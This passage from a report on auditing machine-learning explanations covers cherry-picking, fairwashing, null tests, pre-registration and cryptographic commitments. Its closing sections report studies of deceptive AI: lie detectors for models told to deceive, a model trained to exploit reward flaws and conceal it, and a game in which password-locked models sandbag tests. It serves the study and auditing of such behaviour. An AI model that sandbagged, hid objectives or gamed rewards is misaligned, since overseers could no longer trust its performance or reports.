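The result is the complete Rashomon set for that class, dataset and tolerance, so a range of importance calculated from it is exact. A developer can still choose the class and the tolerance, but can't leave out an inconvenient tree without breaking the rule that defines the set.

This shortcut doesn't work for a deep network. Its weights can take a practically unlimited number of values, and changing one weight can change the answer for every applicant. There is usually no finished part whose errors stay the same when the rest changes. Researchers therefore train several networks and look at how much they vary.

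A small sample can easily miss an unusual explanation. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, 50 independent runs have a 61% chance of missing an explanation that one run in 100 produces. If one run in ten produces it, nine runs like Trott's would miss it 39% of the time. The observed range of importance scores also grows with the number of runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 2.3 standard deviations for five networks and 4.5 for 50, so a developer who retrains five times would report about half the range of one who retrains 50 times.

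More runs won't solve the whole problem, because ordinary training favours some solutions over others. A network that ignores gender may be just as accurate as the others but never appear when developers change only the seed. Someone could still find it by changing the training objective to penalise the use of gender. The undirected and directed searches of the heart-disease data differed in the same way.

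An observed range is a lower bound on the true range if the importance scores are exact. But if a small test set makes the scores noisy, even identical networks will seem to differ. Researchers can estimate this noise by scoring the same network on several test sets.

A complete list of trees doesn't provide the missing upper bound for networks. If a class of networks can reproduce every tree on the list, the networks' range is at least as wide as the trees' range at the same maximum loss. But the best network may be more accurate than the best tree. If the maximum loss for networks is set relative to the best network, it could exclude every tree on the list, and then neither range would bound the other.

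The problem is worst for the largest models, because an auditor may have only one training run to examine. Trott accepts that most models have no alternative seeds available. With only one run, the observed range is zero, however much other runs would have differed.

### Building the explanation into a large model

Another approach is to train the large model so that its explanation is part of its computation. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first built a system that labels text with over 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to styles such as sarcasm. They then added a module just before the model's output that has to express what the model has computed in terms of concepts. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

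score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

If the word "nurse" scores 8, for example, 5 points might come from a known concept such as hospitals, 2 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. Unknown concepts are directions that the model learns without human labels. During training, Madsen and colleagues penalised the model for misidentifying the labelled concepts, for leaving a large remainder and for repeating information from the known concepts in the unknown ones.

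They also trained the model to fill in masked words, so it learned to treat the mask as missing information. They can therefore measure how much a word in the prompt matters by replacing it with the mask and comparing the outputs. In an ordinary language model, deleting a word or replacing it with zeros may produce an input unlike anything in training, and the change in output may partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

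Steerling-8B reportedly comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training.

A better test is Madsen and colleagues' comparison of models with and without the concept module, using the same data and training methods, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. The results give no sign that this reduction grows with scale, but they can't establish that it is fixed. In ordinary next-word models, the fitted loss fell faster with the module than without it, which would mean that the module eventually improves performance. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest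 models, where the module takes up most of the parameters (about 89% at 10 million) and makes the starting point worse. At 8 billion parameters it takes up about 4%.

They also used the smaller models to predict how Steerling-8B would turn out. This is a useful test, because the large model could have shown the predictions to be wrong:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
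| Validation loss | 2.61 | 2.72 | Lower |
| Share of the output from concepts | 91.5% | 87.6% | Higher |
| Match between concepts and their labels, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 | Higher |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts | 2.157 | 1.550 | Lower |

The first three predictions were slightly too optimistic, and the overlap was considerably lower than predicted. The 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, so it isn't the share of the output that a person can trace to a labelled idea. A language model rated how well each concept matched its label, based on the words that the concept makes more likely.

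Madsen and colleagues argue from the design of their method that independent runs would agree. Every run uses the same list of concepts, mask and way of adding up contributions, so an auditor would get explanations in the same terms each time. But one run could give a concept labelled "hospitals" 5 points and another could give it 1. The confidence intervals for their scaling results don't show how much runs would differ, because they come from resampling the errors around fitted curves, not from repeating the training.

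The label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The points it contributes would be exactly right, but an auditor looking for the influence of gender would see only "sports". They say their design doesn't make the entire model understandable, and the layers that decide which concepts are active remain as hard to interpret as in any other transformer.

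### What to show before using a small-model finding in an audit

Suppose a developer finds a direction in a small model's activations that signals deception, and wants to cite it in an audit of a much larger model. The developer first needs to specify whether the direction itself, the algorithm that uses it, or only the method for finding it should carry over. Evidence that the algorithm recurs in models of other sizes wouldn't justify monitoring the same layer in the large model, because it could be at a different layer. The method could also work on the large model without that model being honest.

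The developer then has to find the mechanism again in the large model and test it there by intervening on it. The tests should include inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism, since a simplified account of a network can match it almost perfectly on familiar inputs and fail on others. The developer should test the version they plan to deploy, because the components responsible for a behavior can change with further training.

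Results from several model sizes are more convincing if the developer writes down a prediction for the next size before testing it, as the Steerling-8B comparison illustrates. The developer should also report the mechanisms that didn't recur, so the auditor can tell how often findings from smaller models hold in larger ones.

For a claim about one deployed model, evidence from that model is enough, and the small-model finding mainly helps the auditor decide where to look. A claim that a training process reliably produces honest models needs repeated runs. Even if a mechanism appears in all nine independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs without it is 28%. That limit applies only to models of the size and type that the developer trained in those runs.

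## Testing whether a finding is a product of selection

Interpretability methods can produce convincing findings about networks that have learned nothing. So when a developer reports that a layer of a language model represents deception, an auditor needs to know what the same method finds where no such mechanism exists, and how unusual the result is among all those the developer could have reported.

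### Randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis. Some points in the salmon's brain appeared to respond significantly to the photographs' emotional content. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some reached significance by chance.

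The interpretability version, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, uses BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. The researchers gave this untrained network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

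These two results mislead for different reasons. If an analyst tests 20 directions in each of BERT's 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 correlations will be significant by chance. The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction, which they expect would remove these chance results. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network's activations still preserve information about the words in a review. A sentence containing "terrible" produces different activations from one containing "superb", so the probe can detect sentiment even though the network did not compute it.

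The proposed test compares the trained network with randomised copies of itself. The researchers score the finding on the trained network, for example by the probe's accuracy, then apply the same method to B copies with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + B)

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B copies, the lowest possible p is 1/(1 + B), so 20 copies are enough to reach the 5% level.

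The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each time. On film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over those networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might have confirmed it. But a developer who compared the probe only with guessing could have got a similar result from an untrained network.

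Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The other layers still contained this information, but much of it came directly from the words.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between random and trained was about 25 standard deviations. The model's layers do learn something about geography, but much less than the probe's accuracy alone would suggest.

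Even if the researchers randomise all the weights, a test at the 5% level lets through up to one random network in 20, so the paper's claim that no false finding of this kind can survive is too strong. The test keeps the rate within that limit, provided that the developer doesn't run it on many findings and report only the ones that pass.

### What to randomise

Full randomisation is one of several null tests that the paper proposes, and they answer different questions:

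- Randomising one block of the network shows whether the finding depends on what that block learned.
- Shuffling the labels, so that reviews no longer match their sentiment, shows whether the method is fitting noise. The untrained BERT probe might well pass, because the link between words and sentiment is real.
- Rotating a layer's activations mixes its neurons together. This can test a claim about individual neurons, but not a linear probe, which can work equally well after the rotation.
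- Using a partly trained version of the model shows whether the finding depends on later training.

Several of these tests take one run of the model or less, so compute is rarely a good reason to skip them. But a developer who picks the null after seeing the results can pick a weak one. For example, the neurons for capital cities passed a comparison with random neurons but looked irrelevant when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other prompts.

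Sparse autoencoders need such a comparison too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied them to transformers with random weights and still found apparently interpretable features. One likely reason is that text is itself structured, and a random network preserves some of that structure. If a developer reports that most of an autoencoder's features have sensible labels, the auditor needs the same figure for an autoencoder applied to a randomised copy of the model. A high figure for the trained model alone is weak evidence that the features describe anything the model learned.

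### Failures that a null test misses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed or sample, or the analyst ran many tests without correction | Repeated runs and statistical correction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | Reporting how much error remains |
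| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or reporting all the explanations |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The analyst measures one thing and claims another, such as citing a probe as proof that the network computes a concept | Null tests |

The film-review example combines the first and last of these. A null test can't resolve non-identifiability, because several explanations can all do better than a randomised network.

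The paper illustrates this with a network that has two internal components, A and B. Both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so requiring the smallest circuit does not determine which one to choose.

Interventions can distinguish between the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the network's output in both cases. In a large network, however, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

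Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, met these criteria. The circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

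The second criterion is the most useful for guarding against selection effects. In the two-component network, disabling A leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the behaviour isn't confined to A. Passing the first criterion alone would not reveal this.

### Correcting for the number of analyses

The standard remedy for running many tests is to demand stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Suppose a developer reports that a probe for deception beat its null with p = 0.01:

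| Analyses the developer ran | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

The result is significant at the 5% level if the developer ran up to five analyses, but not if they ran 20. The reported probe is identical in every row, so the auditor can't use it to work out how many analyses were run. If the developer ran 20 and mentions only three, the auditor will calculate 0.03 and accept a result that should have failed.

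A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The analyst sorts the k p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its position / k, and accepts that result and all those before it. The correction requires the p-value of every analysis, including those the developer would prefer not to report, so it depends even more on full disclosure.

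Correction also means that the randomised-network test needs more randomised copies. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, which is low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for five analyses but not for six. To test each of BERT's 12 layers separately, an analyst would need at least 239 copies before any layer could pass.

Repeating the selection on the randomised networks is often better. If the developer reports the best of 12 layers, the auditor also takes the best of 12 layers in each randomised copy and compares the reported result with those. Twenty copies are then enough again. This also avoids overcorrecting when neighbouring layers give similar results, because neighbouring layers in the randomised copies are similar too. But the auditor has to know every choice the developer made, including which prompts and probes they tried and dropped.

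These corrections address false positives, but many selected explanations are true. Bob's explanation to Alice was true, and no adjustment to a p-value would reveal the one he withheld. In such cases, the auditor has to compare the reported explanation with the alternatives.

### Explanation histograms

Sharma and colleagues showed in experiments how quickly a search can find a favourable model, and they suggest using much the same search for auditing. An auditor with the raw data trains models using many plausible combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. The auditor then plots the importance of the relevant feature across all the models and marks the developer's reported value. Sharma and colleagues call this plot an explanation histogram and suggest a hypothesis test for values in the extreme tails.

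They don't give a formula, but the one for randomised networks works here as well. If the auditor runs m pipelines and b of them give a value at least as extreme as the reported one, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Suppose a lender reports that gender ranks ninth out of ten features. The auditor runs 99 pipelines, and gender ranks ninth or lower in two of them. Counting the lender's own result, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The lender's result is unusual, and the auditor can ask why the lender made the choices that led to it.

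Now suppose gender ranks that low in 30 of the 99 pipelines. Then p is 31/100, or 0.31, and the lender's result doesn't stand out. But if 30% of pipelines give the favourable result, a lender who tries five has an 83% chance of finding at least one. The test is weakest when the favourable result is common, which is also when a developer can find it by trying only a few pipelines.

A histogram of results across pipelines is better at revealing selection when a developer reports the most extreme result they can find. If they take the most favourable of k randomly chosen pipelines, the chance that it falls in the most favourable 5% of all pipelines is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five pipelines and 64% for 20. A directed search can find even more extreme results. The model found this way in the heart-disease data, for example, would probably have looked very unusual on a histogram.

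The p-value is valid only if an honest developer's pipeline resembles a random draw from the auditor's. A hospital might handle missing blood tests unusually because its doctors know why the tests are missing, and an automatic search might never try that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the explored pipelines may be unrepresentative and recommend using knowledge of the field to choose them. They describe the aim as finding out how sensitive the explanation is, rather than reconstructing what the developer did. On that view, the second histogram is informative despite its p-value of 0.31, because it shows that the data don't settle how much gender matters.

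Sharma and colleagues also propose examining the pipeline directly. A reviewer could draw the code's pipeline as a graph, do the same for the pipeline in the written report or for normal practice in the field, and count the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. This might expose a strange step even when the explanation looks ordinary. However, extracting a pipeline from code or text is difficult, and published pipelines aren't necessarily good.

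### Detecting cherry-picking at three levels of access

A histogram requires the data and a lot of computation. Hinns and colleagues studied what an auditor can detect when given different amounts of information about how a provider produced its counterfactual explanations. Whether an explanation is cherry-picked depends on the provider's true specification, but the auditor sees at most the one the provider states.

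| Access | What the auditor sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural | The stated models, methods, ranking rule, code and seeds | Reruns for 10 and 100 people |
| Partial procedural | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Up to 50 seeds per setting, with 500 people |
| Explanation-only | The explanations themselves | Mathematical arguments and a toy example |

Hinns and colleagues ran their experiments on the Adult census data with a random forest. In the full-access case, they ran DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, with ten seeds for each person. The fictional provider told the auditor that it chose the closest explanation, but it avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor reran everything for ten people and detected the cherry-picking by finding explanations closer than those the provider had reported.

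When the provider instead claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest features, the auditor found no discrepancy for the same ten people. Many explanations change the same number of features, so the provider could usually find one that avoided the sensitive features and still changed as few as any other. When the auditor checked 100 people, the reported explanation changed more features than the best available explanation for eight of them.

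The size of the audit therefore matters. If 8% of cases contain a detectable discrepancy, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of containing none. An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A more precise ranking rule, with fewer ties, would also help.

A larger sample can't solve the main problem with full access, which is that the provider decides what to disclose. Rerunning ten disclosed seeds shows that the reported explanations could have come from the stated procedure, but not whether the provider also ran other seeds, methods or ranking rules and left them out. Every rerun can match perfectly even if the provider chose the ranking rule after seeing the explanations.

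For partial access, Hinns and colleagues took the DiCE runs described earlier and compared those that couldn't change sensitive features with the unrestricted ones on average sparsity, proximity and plausibility. Changing the random seeds often moved these averages more than the restriction did, and the restricted runs frequently fell near the middle of the unrestricted ones. An auditor looking for unusually low-quality explanations would have missed the restriction.

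This is a fair test of quality measures, but an auditor could also count which features the explanations change. Suppose unrestricted explanations change sex, relationship or marital status 20% of the time. The chance that none of 50 explanations does so is about 1 in 70,000, so an auditor would easily notice if these changes never appeared. The provider might reply that it leaves these features out because applicants can't act on them, which is often a reasonable policy. The auditor would then know about the restriction and could decide whether it was acceptable, or ask for a separate test of those features.

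Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking unless the possible models, methods and ranking rules are limited. Without limits, any explanation could have come from some combination of the three. Finding a single better explanation would prove cherry-picking, but proving that none took place requires ruling out every alternative.

Knowing the type of model can help. In their toy example, a lender approves people of one gender if their income is above 50,000 and people of the other gender if it is 50,000 or less. The lender would explain to some rejected applicants that they needed a higher income and to others that they needed a lower one. In a linear model, raising income moves everyone's score in the same direction, so if the lender claimed to use one, a single explanation of each kind would be enough to contradict the claim. This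 only exposes a false claim about the model, though, and a lender with a more flexible model could give both explanations truthfully.

### Checking an explanation against the model

An auditor can test whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour instead of comparing it with alternative explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, from January 2026, proposes a method called AXE for this and reports that it detects fairwashed explanations with a 100% success rate.

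AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tries to predict the model's decision for a person from the decisions for the people most similar on those features. If a loan model decides entirely by gender, an explanation that names gender should score close to 100%, because applicants of the same gender get the same decision. An explanation that names an irrelevant feature should score lower.

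The researchers tested this on one known type of manipulation, in which a model decides by race or gender but leads explanation methods to name a harmless feature. They used three tabular datasets and ten configurations. For each model, they wrote explanations by hand that each named a single feature as important. AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the misleading ones no higher than 0.765. They also tested two existing measures, which change features and record how the model's output changes. One failed in three of the ten configurations and the other in seven.

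Ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% even if the configurations were independent, but they shared datasets and the same basic manipulation. The models were also unusually easy to explain, since each used only one protected feature on real cases. Most models combine many features, so no single feature would predict their decisions nearly as well.

Correlated features would narrow the gap between AXE's scores for right and wrong explanations. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose neighbourhood income is above average, and applicants' own incomes correlate with it at 0.95. If both follow a normal distribution, whether an applicant's own income is above average predicts the decision about 90% of the time. An explanation that wrongly named the applicant's income could therefore score around 0.9. An auditor would need to compare that with the score for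 neighbourhood income to notice the error.

Nor would AXE detect a developer who chose among near-equivalent models, because a correct explanation of the chosen model should get a high score.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, come closer to testing that kind of selection. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the right answer. The tester specifies how the output should change when the input changes, then looks for violations. Spieker and colleagues specified five relations that should hold between a model's predictions and its explanations, two of which compare different models.

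They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They explained each model's predictions for 50 cases with SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
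|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature has more effect than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each reacts more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing a feature with almost no importance has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
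| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations had some value, since their rankings of features correlated with measured effects at 0.29 to 0.71, compared with about zero for the random scores used as a null test. But the exact sizes the explanations gave were often unreliable.

The third relation matters most for selection. Suppose a lender chooses a model because its explanation ranks income first, while a rival model's explanation ranks gender first. If that difference is real, changing an applicant's gender should affect the rival more than the chosen model. In the study, two-thirds to three-quarters of such pairs failed the test. Three-quarters would fail if both comparisons in each pair were independent coin tosses. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations of near-equivalent models often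 come from the explanation method. A lender who picks a model for its explanation may therefore get a better explanation but not a model that behaves differently.

Few pairs disagreed, about 10–12% with SHAP and 3% or less with LIME. Spieker and colleagues warn against concluding that selection was impossible when LIME gives an auditor the same top feature for every model, because LIME may obscure real differences between the models.

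The violation rates also depend on how much the tester changes each feature. Spieker and colleagues chose these amounts after preliminary experiments. Changing one feature alone can create unrealistic cases, such as a house with many more bedrooms but the same number of rooms. Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate an explanation, not as proof that it is wrong. They haven't yet tried the method on deep networks.

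### Limits on detecting fairwashing

Surrogate models are also difficult to test because an imperfect surrogate has to disagree with the model somewhere. Hinns and colleagues describe how Shamsabadi and colleagues look for fairwashing by comparing a surrogate's fidelity between groups. A surrogate that imitates the model well for men but badly for women is suspicious. But some difference between groups is inevitable, and Hinns and colleagues report that nobody can completely rule out fairwashing in general.

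Equal fidelity can be misleading too. The surrogate in the earlier example that halved the gap in approval rates had a fidelity of 95% for both men and women. Its errors were all refusals for men and all approvals for women, so an auditor would have to check the kind of error as well as the number to notice that the gap had shrunk.

Aïvodji and colleagues found that misleading surrogates also work for new people and other models, so they expected that detection "will be difficult in practice".

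An auditor may do better with information that the developer doesn't control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests whether two sources of information about a model are consistent. On the Adult data, this test detected altered answers 57% of the time for one kind of manipulation and 80% for another. These rates are useful, but an audit would still miss 43% of cases of the first kind.

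### Interpreting unusual and ordinary results

Suppose 1,000 developers each submit an explanation. Of these, 100 chose the most favourable of 20 pipelines, and the other 900 used the first pipeline they tried. An auditor flags any explanation in the most favourable 5% of the histogram. This catches 64 of the 100 but also flags 45 of the 900, so about 41% of the flagged developers did not select among pipelines.

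Some of the others may have selected their results without meaning to. The analyst who fixed her treatment of missing incomes because postcode ranked first could easily have a result in the tail of a histogram. An unusual result shows that the explanation is sensitive to choices such as hers. To establish intent, the auditor needs other evidence, such as dated records or messages.

For an explanation that isn't flagged, the chance that the developer selected it falls from 10% to 4%. This is some reassurance, but it depends on developers searching for extreme results. If 30% of pipelines are favourable and the 100 developers each stop at the first favourable one, only about 17 will land in the extreme 5%. The chance that an unflagged explanation was selected is then about 9%, almost the same as before the test.

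## Audit designs that limit selection

Auditors will often miss selection if they look for it afterwards, so Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the developer's choices before anyone sees the results. An audit usually needs several restrictions, because a developer who can't choose the explanation method may still choose the model or the examples.

### Fixing the explanation specification in advance

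If a developer gives the auditor an explanation specification before producing any explanations, they can't later switch to a method or ranking rule that gives a more flattering result. Hinns and colleagues want the specification to include every setting and random seed. It should also limit the search by number of iterations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware.

Psychologists adopted pre-registration, the practice of declaring a study's hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, after questionable research methods had produced many false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that interpretability researchers declare in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will accept and how they will measure error. For a circuit, they might declare the prompts and interventions, the maximum number of components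 and the highest acceptable error.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 without knowing which were flawed. They fixed the plan and the judging rules before training any model, and the list of planted flaws before any audit. They then made seven amendments before the first audit, when no result could have influenced the changes. They also disclosed that they had left out two planned calculations and added them only after seeing the main results.

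The main drawback of fixing a rule in advance is that it may turn out to be a bad rule. Liu and Yang had decided that most kinds of reported problem would count only if they changed the model's average output by at least 0.25 (in log-odds, the scale these models use for risk). They expected at most 10% of reports to fail this check, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable ones did. On closer inspection, most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to count, and only 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't found in the model. If Liu and Yang had been free to change the rule, they could have published only the 15% figure. They published both and labelled the 15% as post hoc.

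Pre-registration also can't show what happened before the registration date. A developer can try ten specifications privately and register the best one, so the safeguard is strongest when the auditor receives the specification before the developer has the model or the data.

### Letting the auditor draw the examples and methods

Developers can't show only successes if they don't choose the examples. In the genomics study, a random sample of SP1 sequences would have been mostly failures. The auditor needs access to the full set of cases, which may contain personal data, and enough expertise to choose suitable methods.

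Examples chosen by someone else can also narrow an investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator summaries of the 50 transcripts that Petri, a program that tests models in many scenarios, had scored as most concerning or bizarre. With the summaries, the investigator queried the model only about a third as often. It detected deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. This happened even though nobody had chosen the transcripts to mislead, so an auditor would do well to run their own queries before reading anything the developer has selected.

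The auditor's choice of tools can also affect what an audit finds. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models, all three tools that used the models' internals helped an auditing agent find a race bias, but one of them, steering, made the agent worse at finding an age bias. An auditor who tries several tools and reports only one creates another selection effect, so auditors should also name their tools in advance. Even then, a developer who hires the auditor can choose one whose usual methods suit the developer.

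### Logging every candidate and failed test

A log of every training run and test result prevents a developer from quietly discarding failures. It also lets the auditor work out how much a pass proves, which in the earlier example depended heavily on how many candidates had failed first. Keeping the log takes little extra work, since training software already records most of this. The greater drawback is that showing it to an outsider reveals unreleased products and research that didn't work.

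It is hard to prove that a log is complete, but an auditor can compare it with records that are harder to alter, such as computing bills. If the logged runs account for 700,000 of the 1,000,000 processor-hours that the developer paid for, the auditor can ask about the rest. This check could expose a missing training run, but not an explanation method that took ten seconds to try.

Employees may be the only people who know about an unlogged test. Brundage and colleagues say many of their auditing recommendations depend on, or benefit strongly from, other institutions, including robust protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

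### Repeating the analysis and reporting the range

A developer who has to report results across many seeds or near-equivalent models gains nothing by picking the best one. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) repeated each of their simulated audits 64 times, combining eight seeds for the data and models with eight for the auditor's training. Some of their charts show the average of the 64 runs, and others show the best. If the runs were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A real auditor may have only one attempt and should expect a result closer to the average.

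Sixty-four repetitions are easy for a small loan model, but the developer of a frontier language model may not be able to afford even a second training run. The developer can still repeat the explanation with different seeds and prompts. The developer and auditor also have to agree in advance on what to vary, because a narrow set of variations can make an unstable finding look stable.

### Keeping some tests unseen during development

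Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know an auditor's tests can change a model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can prevent this by using tests the developer hasn't seen, which also show whether a finding holds beyond the cases used to develop it.

Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on replies from four language models that had been told to deceive. They measured how often a detector rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so a score of 0.5 is chance. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. One of those other kinds was a model deliberately choosing a different answer when the user's aims seem harmful, and there the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. A developer could report only the 0.99, which would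 be accurate but would leave out the weaker results.

An unseen test can usually be used only once, because even a "fail" with no details helps the developer choose the next candidate. Tests can also leak by accident. In a review before their first audit, Liu and Yang found that their tool's error messages exposed the layer containing the planted flaw. They fixed this and later checked every tool call for attempts to look inside the tool. A program flagged four calls, all in the few audits where the auditor was allowed to see the weights.

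The developer has to trust that the auditor's secret tests are fair and that the auditor won't change them after seeing the results. Cryptography can help guard against such changes to the tests, and against similar changes to the developer's model.

### What cryptography can certify

All these safeguards fail if the developer deploys a different model from the one the auditor examined. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. At the start of the audit, the developer can send the auditor a hash of the weights combined with a random number, which commits the developer to those weights without revealing them. An auditor with access to the deployed weights can later recompute the hash and check whether it matches. The auditor can commit to a set of secret tests in the same way.

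An auditor without the weights can ask for a zero-knowledge proof that a given output came from running the committed model on a given input. The proof keeps the weights secret, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model, so this method suits small models and samples of decisions better than everything a large language model writes.

A simpler check is to send ordinary queries to the live service and compare its answers with those of the audited model. If a substitute model differs on 2% of decisions, 200 queries have a 98% chance of revealing at least one difference. This works for a loan model that always gives the same answer to the same application, but it is harder for a chatbot whose answers vary by chance.

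Commitments and proofs do not show that the developer chose the model fairly. Suppose a lender trains 200 models, picks the one whose explanation ranks gender last, commits to it and proves every output. Every proof would be valid, because each shows only that a stated computation ran on a committed model.

Commitments can limit selection if the developer makes them before choosing. For example, a lender could commit to the training data and code, then draw the random seed jointly with the auditor. The lender picks a secret number, say 61, and sends the auditor a commitment to it. The auditor replies with 75, the lender reveals the 61, and they use the last two digits of the sum, 36, as the seed. As long as one of them picked at random, the other couldn't steer the result. If the auditor can then rerun the training, or check a proof of it, the auditor knows the lender didn't try 200 seeds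 and pick this one. But the lender could still have tried different data and code in private before committing.

### Blind auditing exercises

These safeguards limit what the developer can choose, but the auditor also has to be able to find problems. Researchers can test that ability by planting a problem in a model and not telling the auditors what it is.

In the best-known exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing about this training found the objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the successes to access to the weights and training data, and add that the team that could only query the model failed.

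That fits the argument for more access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. All the teams also examined the same model, so the exercise can't measure how often they would find a different objective. And because that model had a hidden objective, the exercise can't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model.

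The UK AI Security Institute's exercise addressed this last problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers.

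| Phase | Time allowed | Methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes for deception | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 person-hours | As in phase 1, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 |

In phase 1, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. Its final score was no better than if it had called every model a sandbagger. Further training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

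After learning the answers, the researchers tried other methods, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues rightly caution that success at this stage is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. Someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer. Taylor and colleagues also note that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

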